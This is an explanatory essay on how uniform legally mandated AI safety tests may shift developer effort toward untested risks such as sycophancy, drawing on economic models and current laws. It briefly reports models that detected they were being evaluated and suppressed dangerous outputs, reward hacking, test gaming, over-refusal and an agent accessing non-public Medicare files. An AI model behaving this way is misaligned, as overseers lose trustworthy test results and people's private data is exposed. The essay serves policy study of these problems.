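# How uniform mandated safety evaluations change what AI developers compete on

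## What the law requires developers to test, and what could shift

A uniform mandated evaluation is a test that the law requires of every covered developer, with the same method and the same pass mark or reporting format. A developer here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models and offers them to others. Governments have used such tests on cars and household appliances for decades, and some are now considering them for AI models. Their effect on competition is an open question. Once every firm in a market has to reach the same mark, reaching it no longer sets any of them apart, and firms may compete instead on features the test leaves out.

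Suppose a law requires two developers of chat assistants to test each new model on the same 1,000 questions about biological weapons, and a model can be sold only if it refuses at least 95% of them. Both companies' models pass, and the regulator publishes only that they passed, so neither company can use the result to win customers. The first company cuts its price. The second has moved the staff who checked its models for flattery to the weapons questions, and because users like an assistant that agrees with them, its next model agrees with them more. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It can harm users, for example when a model tells someone who wants to stop taking their medicine that they can, and the required questions don't test for it.

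### Four possible results

In the example, refusing weapons questions is the tested property, the feature that the required test scores. Price and sycophancy are both untested properties, though only sycophancy bears on safety. Displacement occurs when the test causes developers to shift effort or competition from tested to untested properties. It is often harmless. If developers can no longer outdo each other on weapons refusals and compete on price, speed and ease of use instead, customers gain and nobody is less safe. A regulator can ignore or even welcome such displacement.

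Neglect is the harmful form of displacement, in which an untested safety property gets worse because effort has moved to the tested one. Developers put safety staff and computing time into the required test, because failing it keeps the product off the market, and put commercial effort into whatever customers notice. Sycophancy can miss out on both kinds of effort, because the test does not measure it and many users enjoy it. Developers are likely to neglect other safety properties less. For example, customers notice leaks of their private data, so developers have their own reasons to keep working to prevent them.

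A developer games a test when it raises the score without a matching improvement in the property the test is meant to measure. If the test's 1,000 questions leak, the developer can train its model to refuse those exact questions, but the model may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Goodhart's law describes this problem more generally. It holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people gain by scoring well on it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. An AI model's score can also stop reflecting the property without anyone intending it. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which models detected that they were being evaluated and suppressed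 dangerous outputs during the test.

Spillover is the opposite effect, in which a developer's work to pass a required evaluation also improves a property that the evaluation does not test. A filter built to catch requests about biological weapons may also catch requests about chemical weapons, and testers hired for the evaluation may happen to find faults that it does not cover.

All four results can occur in one company in the same year, and some cases fit none of them neatly. One is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. A developer that makes its model refuse every question containing the word "virus" will probably score well. This is not gaming in the strict sense, because the model does give dangerous help less often, and no effort has moved away from other work. But a biology student with a harmless question about viruses also gets no answer.

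Harmless redirection and neglect look the same to a regulator who sees only the required scores. Telling them apart requires measuring the untested safety properties, and the law does not mandate those measurements.

### What makes a test uniform

Two test results are comparable only if the tests use the same items (the questions or tasks), method and pass mark. The method includes how many attempts the model gets, whether it has a web browser or other tools, and whether the developer's safety filters are on. A model with ten attempts and a browser may complete dangerous tasks that it fails with one attempt and no tools, so two developers can use identical items and still report results that are not comparable.

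A pass mark creates a minimum quality standard, a level of one quality that every product in a market must legally reach. If the public learns only who passed, a developer gains little by scoring far above the mark. A law can instead require developers to publish scores in a common format, with no pass mark. Developers then still have a reason to compete on the tested property and should have less reason to shift to untested ones, but they are more tempted to game the score.

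As of December 2026, none of the main Western laws on the most capable models requires a uniform test in this full sense. China's standard for generative AI services comes much closer, with common question categories and pass rates.

### The European Union

On paper, the EU's AI Act has the most demanding testing requirements. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Mills, the European Commission can demand source code and model weights, the EU AI Office can run its own evaluations, and providers that do not comply can be fined up to €15 million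 or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU has not specified which methods would satisfy the duty to use "standardised protocols", as Mills also notes, and no settled standards exist. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply, fills only part of the gap. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each signatory writes its own safety framework, defines its own risk tiers and picks evaluations that suit its model.

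### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws leave even more to the developer. The first, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

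The main requirement, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is that a large developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the developer sets itself. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. Two developers can therefore comply fully while using different tests and thresholds and publishing reports that readers cannot compare.

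*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes this as a deliberate choice. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later policy without mandating methods that may soon be outdated.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, follows the same plan and covers nearly the same ten subjects. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Those rules could introduce a common format, which the statute itself does not prescribe.

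Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the third state law to follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core regulatory template. It is the only one of the three that requires audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company, and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements apply from 1 January 2028.

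Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements and how well its internal controls work. The auditor does not run a common test on the models, so a developer with a demanding framework and one with a lax framework can both receive a clean report. The text also calls for machine-readable assessment summaries, which would make comparison easier but would not make the tests uniform.

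In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Developers therefore have some reason to promise little, since each added promise is another they could be fined for breaking. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and ask why one developer promises less than the rest. It isn't clear from the statutes which incentive is stronger.

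The state laws do set a uniform scope for the risks they cover. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes sycophancy and most harms that affect people one at a time. If developers set their safety budgets to match the statutes, work on the covered risks could displace work on those harms, even though each developer chooses its own tests. The pressure should be weaker than under a common test, because developers aren't compared on a shared score.

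### US federal policy and Australia

The United States has no mandatory federal test. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.

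Several bills would go further. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to a common examination. Developers would have to give covered models to the National Security Agency before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. Because one agency would examine all covered models, it would probably use a common method.

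Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Developers would then face one set of federal rules on those subjects. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under that version, states could add further requirements. None of these bills had become law by early December, and AP found no consensus in Congress on which ideas would survive.

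Australia is at an earlier stage. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* announces a set of Australian Standards for AI in general terms. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare data portal, ministers said that these standards would include mandatory safety duties for frontier companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that companies would have to let the country's AI Safety Institute independently evaluate their models. Having one public body test every model would make evaluations much more uniform. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that the announcement came with no draft legislation, starting date or threshold.

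| Rule | Who picks the test | Common pass mark | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies and their auditors | None | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developer | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | None | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developer, under protocols still unsettled | None | In force |
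| Australian AI Standards | Probably the AI Safety Institute | Undecided | Announced, no draft bill |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | None; release generally depends on its recommendations | Introduced, not passed |

### The comparison that any claim of displacement needs

Showing that a mandated test displaced other safety work requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gave sycophantic answers to 10% of suitable questions before a common weapons test became law and to 14% a year later. The increase alone would not show that the test led developers to neglect sycophancy. If competition for users would have raised the rate to 14% anyway, the test had no effect on it. If the rate would have reached 18% without the test, the test had a spillover benefit of four percentage points,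 but a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that it made sycophancy worse.

For AI, it is hard to know what developers would have done without the laws. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act includes a finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The Act's effect is what it adds to that practice, which may be modest for companies that were already doing most of it.

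There is also no obvious group to compare them with. Developers below the $500 million line are exempt from the heaviest duties, but they differ from the largest developers in customers, staff and products. The three states' starting dates are a year apart, which would normally help with a comparison, but probably helps little here because a company that sells the same model everywhere has no reason to keep a separate safety programme for Illinois. Other events also affect safety effort at the same time. After the Medicare breach, a developer might well have assigned more people to controlling its agents even if no legislature had acted.

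A baseline would help more than any improvement in methods. To get one, someone would have to measure sycophancy, over-refusal and other properties that a common test would probably leave out, in the same way across developers, for some time before that test becomes law.

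## Economic models of effort on tested and untested properties

Without such a baseline, the case for expecting displacement rests largely on economic theory and evidence from other markets. Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts, where an employer can measure only part of what a worker does. Their models contain no data about AI and can't show whether a required test would lead developers to neglect other safety work. They do show what would have to be true for that to happen, and when the loss would outweigh the gain.

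### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard account, begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills tested in standardised exams. Most economic models of the time assumed the worker had a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' argument.

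In the multitask model, an agent (the teacher) works for a principal (the school) and divides effort between two tasks. The school can score only one of them, with some error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point. The teacher adds effort to the scored task until any more would be more trouble than the bonus is worth, so a larger bonus leads to more effort on that task. The effect on the other task depends on whether work on one makes the other harder or easier. If drills leave less time for creative writing, the tasks are substitutes, and a larger bonus makes the teacher cut back on creative writing. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier to prepare, the tasks are complements, and the teacher does more of both. The model assumes that teachers would teach some creative writing without any bonus, since otherwise the bonus would have nothing to displace.

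Under these assumptions the school's best bonus per point is

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on the scored task, and B₂ is the equivalent for the unscored task. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and is positive when the tasks are substitutes. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more costly as the teacher does more of it. The second bracket covers the cost of tying the teacher's pay to an unreliable score, where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the size of the scoring error.

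The first bracket determines whether a bonus is worth paying. For each extra unit of scored effort, the teacher drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unscored effort, so the school gains B₁ and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. If the loss is larger, the best bonus is zero or negative. The scoring error does not appear in this bracket, so a perfectly accurate exam would have the same problem. A regulator facing the same tradeoff can't fix it by making the required test more precise.

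Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, and the contractor can move effort freely between them and punctuality. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

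Their evidence is consistent with the model but does not prove it. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. But they acknowledge that the difference could also plausibly arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, and each change would void the deadline. Prendergast (1999), a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, states the general prediction that people in complex jobs will typically not work under explicit performance contracts.

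Unlike a bonus, a legal pass mark creates a very strong incentive up to the mark and none above it. A lower mark, or no test, is the equivalent of a smaller bonus.

In the model, an employer can also split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest. Strong incentives for the first person then don't draw effort away from the second person's tasks. A developer could copy this by giving sycophancy its own staff and budget. This would probably help only partly, because both teams would still be training the same AI model, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their theory exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks.

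### Measures that diverge from the goal

The economist George Baker studied a related problem in 1992. In his model, the performance measure credits work equally in situations where it is valuable and situations where it isn't. The worker can tell these situations apart but the employer can't, so the worker puts in the most effort where credit is easiest to earn.

This can happen within a single tested property. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 weapons questions in the earlier example ask for facts found in any textbook, and 100 ask for steps that an attacker would struggle to find elsewhere. A developer whose model refuses 85% of the questions needs 100 more refusals to reach the 95% mark. If the textbook questions are easier to train on, the developer will get the extra refusals from those, and the model will pass while remaining almost as dangerous as before.

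Baker's problem depends on whether the work that raises a model's score also makes the model safer. Safer models may well have scored higher on these questions before the law existed, but that correlation doesn't show what effect the work has. Goodhart's law describes what happens when the work raises scores without improving safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that Baker's model is a special case of theirs, in which work in each situation is a separate task and the employer can't tell the tasks' results apart. Both models imply that the employer should reward the measure less strongly than if it captured everything that mattered.

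### A worked example

A small example shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of these papers. A developer puts effort t into tested safety, such as refusing weapons questions, and effort u into untested safety, such as avoiding sycophancy. Each unit of effort produces one unit of safety. Customers value both equally, so the developer earns t + u. Its costs are

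½(t² + u²) + k·t·u

Because the terms are squared, each further unit of work costs more than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one kind of safety affects the cost of the other. If k is positive, the two kinds of work compete for the same resources, and if it is negative, each lowers the cost of the other.

One more unit of untested safety earns the developer 1 and costs u + k·t, so it chooses u = 1 − k·t. When no law applies, it chooses t = 1 − k·u by the same reasoning. With k = 0.5, u and t then both equal about 0.67.

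Now a law requires t = 1.2. The developer complies and cuts untested safety to u = 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. Tested safety rises by 0.53 and untested safety falls by 0.27. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.6, so half of the gain in tested safety comes from added effort and the other half from effort shifted away from untested safety.

Each extra unit of tested safety reduces untested safety by k units, so the floor does net harm only if a unit of untested safety is worth more than 1/k units of tested safety. That threshold is 2 units here, and it would be 10 if k were 0.1. This is the same condition as in the bonus formula, because C₁₂ is k and C₂₂ is 1. It ignores the developer's profit, which falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Evidence that a test displaced some safety work therefore does not show that the test did net harm. If a weapons test displaced work on sycophancy, a critic would also have to say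 how many flattered users would outweigh a small reduction in the chance of an attack, and people will disagree about that.

Untested safety may also become more valuable as it gets scarcer, in which case the height of the floor matters. Suppose that the public's benefit is t multiplied by u, so that either kind of safety is worthless without the other. Without a law, the benefit is 0.44. A floor of 1 raises it to 0.5, its maximum. A floor of 1.33 brings it back to 0.44, and any higher floor is worse than no law. At a floor of 2, the developer stops untested safety work and the benefit is zero.

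With k = −0.5, the same law has the opposite effect on untested safety. The developer starts from t = u = 2, because work on each kind of safety makes the other easier. If the law requires t = 2.5, untested safety rises through spillover to u = 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25. Both kinds of safety increase, so the test does not reduce overall safety, however the two are weighted.

The example assumes that customers pay for untested safety, which is doubtful for sycophancy. If they paid half as much for it, and k were 0.5, the developer would choose t = 1 and u = 0 before any law existed, so the test could not reduce effort on untested safety.

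### Adding gaming to the example

Now suppose the regulator sees only a score, t + g, where t is real work on the tested property and g is effort spent gaming the test. Gaming costs ½g² and brings in no customers. With k = 0.5 and a required score of 1.2, the developer chooses the mix at which one more unit of real work, net of what customers pay for it, costs the same as one more unit of gaming. This gives t = 0.97 and g = 0.23, with effort on the untested property, u, at 0.51. The developer's profit is 0.61, compared with 0.56 if it met the requirement without gaming.

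| Case | k | Tested safety (t) | Gaming (g) | Untested safety (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Floor of 1.2, no gaming | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Required score of 1.2, gaming possible | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Required score of 1.2, gaming four times cheaper | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| No test | −0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Floor of 2.5, no gaming | −0.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.25 |

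Gaming reduces both the gain in tested safety and the loss in untested safety. Tested safety now rises by 0.30 and untested safety falls by 0.15, so the ratio is still two to one. If gaming takes very little effort, the test changes little apart from the score. A regulator who makes gaming harder, for instance by withholding the questions, therefore gets more real safety on the tested property but also a larger loss of untested safety.

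That proportion holds only because gaming in this example does not reduce untested safety. If the people who game the test would otherwise work on sycophancy, and gaming raises the cost of untested safety just as real tested work does, the developer ends up at t = 1.1, g = 0.1 and u = 0.4. Untested safety still falls by the full amount, but tested safety rises by less. Net harm then begins when a unit of untested safety is worth about 1.6 units of tested safety, down from 2.

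Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case of manipulation, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. They note that when manipulation wastes effort, whoever offers a bonus should set its size by weighing that waste against the real work it encourages.

### The AI system as the worker

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI, but their agent is the AI system and their principal is the designer who trains it. The system spreads a fixed budget of effort over many qualities, only some of which the evaluation scores. It responds partly to the score and partly to what the designer wants, so only the designer's wishes motivate effort on unscored qualities. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts no more effort into any unscored quality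 than the designer would choose, and usually less.

The paper extends the argument to agents, AI systems that use tools such as browsers and databases. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of what could go wrong. If this is right, a common test would miss more in an agent than in a chat assistant. The paper has no data on how many pairs interact in ways that matter.

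The main result is a weaker argument against mandated tests than it sounds. It compares the system's effort with the designer's ideal, not with its effort without an evaluation, so it doesn't show that testing one quality makes another worse. It also relies on a fixed budget. In the worked example, if the developer's total effort were capped at the 1.33 units it started with, a floor of 1.2 would leave only 0.13 for untested safety instead of 0.4. A fixed budget may describe the last weeks before a release fairly well, but over a year a developer can hire people and buy more computing power.

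In the basic model, each unit of effort improves only one quality. Wang and Huang concede that when one kind of work improves several qualities, the untested ones benefit too. They argue that this reduces underinvestment in the untested qualities but doesn't eliminate it, which is fair when investment is compared with the ideal level. An untested quality could still end up better than it would be with no test.

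### What k stands for in AI development

Several ordinary features of AI companies push k above zero. The researchers who would study sycophancy may be the ones preparing the weapons evaluation. Both projects need computing power and room in the training data, where examples of one behaviour displace examples of another. Both may also have to finish before the same release date. But training methods that improve several behaviours at once push k below zero.

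Reducing one risk in a model can also increase others. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 language models that had each received a defence against one risk, and measured how other risks had changed across safety, fairness and privacy. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, and most of the changes were for the worse. For example, defences against biased answers mostly made models more likely to leak private data. In four cases where a risk had risen, the researchers replaced the defence with a similar amount of harmless extra training. The increase did not appear, so retraining in general was probably not the cause in those cases.

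OpenAI researchers found mostly the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same computing power on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and significantly worse on only 3. When the conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. These gains did not come from more computing power, but the comparison leaves out staff time and release dates, which may be where most of the competition for resources lies.

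The two results are compatible if k depends on how a developer improves the tested property. Many of the defences Meng and colleagues studied were narrow, such as removing particular knowledge from a model or editing the parts that produce stereotypes, whereas the OpenAI team rewarded good judgement in realistic situations. A required refusal rate allows either approach, so developers could pass the same test with different effects on untested properties. This is an inference from two studies that also differ in their models and measures.

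Other results on broad training are mixed. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on examples that left out a category of harm still made a model safer in that category. But the model started as "helpful-only", and safety training may spill over less in a model that has already had a lot of it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines training done between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. The benefits carried over inconsistently to behaviours that the training had not demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data later could override them. Most of those experiments used a single, fairly simple setting.

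No one has measured k for an AI developer. The nearest figure comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who checked whether OpenAI models that rank high on one alignment evaluation also rank high on others. They do, but only slightly, with an average correlation of 0.107 (1 would mean identical rankings). That figure is not an estimate of k, because the models also differ in everything else that OpenAI changed between releases.

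To measure k, we would need to know how many more or fewer resources a developer needs to reduce sycophancy by a given amount after it increases its work on weapons refusals. Outsiders can't see this. k would probably also vary between pairs of properties. Better weapons refusals may make cyberattack refusals easier to achieve but over-refusal harder to avoid, so a single tested property could have a negative k with one untested property and a positive k with another.

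## Economic models of rivals under a common safety floor

The multitask model describes a single worker or company, but a required test applies to every developer in a market, and what a developer gains from extra safety work depends partly on what its rivals do. Economists have long studied similar markets, where a law or an agreement fixes one term of sale for all sellers and lets them choose the others.

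Stigler's *Price and Non-Price Competition* (1968) considers markets in which all sellers charge the same price. If a city sets taxi fares, taxi companies can still compete by running newer cars. Stockbrokers who all charge the same commission can offer free research, and airlines competed on service when regulators set their fares. A seller keeps adding extras as long as the customers they attract bring in more than the extras cost, so the extras use up some of the profit from a high fixed price. Cartels have the same problem, because members who agree on a price can still compete on everything else. *Nonprice Competition*, an antitrust article, hypothesises that this rivalry is a powerful obstacle to collusion.

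If customers learn only that every model passed, safety on the tested property works much like the fixed taxi fare, and developers must attract customers in other ways. Unlike a taxi company, which can't legally charge more than the set fare, a developer can exceed the pass mark. A safety floor also adds to costs, while a high fare leaves a margin on each ride that pays for the newer cars. Stigler's account therefore gives a reason to expect competition to move to untested properties, but it doesn't predict whether those will be price and speed or something that affects safety.

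### When a minimum standard helps buyers

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland explained why a market might need a quality floor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe assistant costs $30 to supply and is worth $40 to a customer, while an unsafe one costs $10 and is worth $12. Customers can't tell them apart. If half the assistants on sale are safe, a customer will pay at most $26, the average value. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe assistant, so its supplier leaves the market and only unsafe ones remain. If a floor keeps out unsafe assistants, customers will pay up to $40 and the safe supplier comes back.

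The floor also removes a cheap product that some people would have bought. In Leland's model, a floor is more likely to do good when buyers care a lot about quality, when better quality costs little to provide, and when buyers place little value on low-quality products. He also warned that an industry that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high, because a high standard keeps competitors out.

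Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) assumes instead that buyers can see quality. Two companies choose their quality levels before they set prices. Without a floor, one company offers high quality and the other low quality, partly because similar products would force them to compete harder on price. A floor makes the low-quality company improve its product. The other company improves its product too, but by less, so the gap narrows and price competition intensifies. In Ronnen's model, a suitably chosen floor leaves every buyer better off.

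Tommaso Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition* (2000) changes one assumption by having the companies choose how much to sell, with prices adjusting until buyers take that amount. A mild floor then lowers total welfare, which counts the companies' profits as well as the buyers' gains.

A simplified example, with numbers from neither paper, shows where the difference arises. Two AI assistants score 10 and 2 for safety, and customers can see the scores. There are 1,000 potential customers, and the most they will pay per point of safety is spread evenly from $0 to $10. Running the assistants costs nothing. A law then sets a safety floor of 3. The developer of the lower-scoring assistant spends $1,000 to reach it, while the safer assistant stays at 10.

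| | Compete on price: no floor | Compete on price: floor of 3 | Compete on quantity: no floor | Compete on quantity: floor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of safer assistant | $42.11 | $37.84 | $47.37 | $45.95 |
| Price of basic assistant | $4.21 | $5.68 | $5.26 | $8.11 |
| Customers of safer assistant | 526 | 541 | 474 | 459 |
| Customers in total | 789 | 811 | 737 | 730 |

When the developers compete on price, the safer one responds to the floor by cutting its price by 10%, and more people buy its assistant. The total value of the assistants to customers, before subtracting what they pay, rises by about $1,490, which is more than the $1,000 cost of meeting the floor. When they compete on quantity, the safer developer sells less, and total value rises by only about $450. Customers as a group still gain, but the developers lose more.

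AI developers fit parts of both models. They pay most of the cost of safety training once per AI model, as Ronnen assumes, although filters that check every answer cost more as use grows. Developers publish prices and change them often, which looks like price competition. But they also commit to data centres years ahead, and David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies that build capacity first and set prices later can reach the same outcome as companies that compete on quantity. Valletti's result may be the better guide when computing power is scarce.

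A larger mismatch is that Ronnen and Valletti both assume buyers pay for quality. A business customer may well pay for better protection of its data. Few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, since most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. None of these economic models includes that benefit. Including it would strengthen the case for a safety floor in either kind of competition.

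### Stopping rivals from undercutting one another

The strongest argument for a common floor is that developers may want to be safer than competition allows. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution level.

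Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. If both take full precautions, the stronger team wins and there is no risk. But the weaker team can get ahead by cutting its precautions from 1 to below 0.7, which gives the stronger team a reason to cut its own. Either team may then win with a substantial chance of disaster. A law requiring full precautions from both would slow them equally, so the stronger team would still win and neither would lose its place by complying.

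Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield make the argument without the extreme setting in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which each company might accept a slower, more careful release if it could trust its rivals to do the same. A common test could supply some of that trust, but only for the property it tests. If the race continues, developers can still compete by doing less of the safety work that the test doesn't cover, and the same pressure that already led them to cut corners gives them a strong reason to do so.

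In the Armstrong model, teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A law that makes developers publish detailed results on dangerous capabilities could therefore increase risk-taking by showing each developer how far ahead its rivals are. A regulator could avoid this by publishing only whether each model passed, but customers would also learn less.

### When a blanket rule is too strict

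A safety floor can also require caution where the risk is small. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more, but an unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below a risk of about 33%, developers as a group do better by going fast, because reaching the prize sooner makes up for the chance of losing it. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any law. Between these thresholds, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize. A penalty on unsafe development helps only in this middle range.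 A regulator who penalises it everywhere also discourages fast development in the low-risk range, and early in a technology's life nobody knows which range applies.

The paper proposes voluntary pledges instead. Before the race, each developer can offer to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both offer. A rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks its pledge, but not one that never pledged. In most versions of the model, careful developers also stop taking precautions when their rival refuses to pledge, so the rival gains no lead by refusing. In the simulations, developers mostly went fast in the low-risk range and mostly worked safely in the other two ranges. Some broke their pledges when punishment harmed the punisher as much as the offender.

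These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Han and colleagues count only the developers' winnings, not harm to anyone else. A 30% chance of disaster can look acceptable in their model because the developer loses only the prize. Counting the harm from a biological weapon attack would shrink the range in which speed is worth the risk, perhaps to almost nothing. The warning about over-regulation is more convincing for errors that mainly annoy the developer's own customers.

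New York's RAISE Act resembles these pledges in that it fines large developers for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. But it doesn't let a developer make its promises conditional on its rivals' promises, and much of the model's result depends on that condition.

### Ceilings, hidden differences and small entrants

Critics of a common floor worry that developers will stop exceeding it. Suppose one developer's model refuses 99% of dangerous weapons requests and another's refuses 80%. A law then requires 95%, and the regulator publishes only who passed. The second developer improves, but the first loses a selling point and may let its model slip to 95% to save money or to refuse fewer harmless requests.

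Whether this makes the public less safe depends on how many people use each model. If each model receives half of the dangerous requests, the share answered falls from 10.5% before the law to 5% afterwards. If the careful developer's model receives nine in ten, the share rises from 2.9% to 5%. In that case the law does harm, even though every developer complies and the worst model has become much safer. However, attackers can choose their model and will probably use whichever refuses least. For deliberate misuse, the least safe model on the market may therefore matter more than the average, which is an argument for the floor.

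The careful developer may also stay at 99% for reasons other than customers comparing scores. It may fear lawsuits or a scandal, or its staff may care about safety. In Ronnen's model, the better company raises its quality when a floor pushes its rival closer, but only because buyers can see the difference and will pay for it. The ceiling objection is therefore strongest where a developer's only reward for exceeding the mark was a reputation for safety, which it loses when results are reported only as pass or fail.

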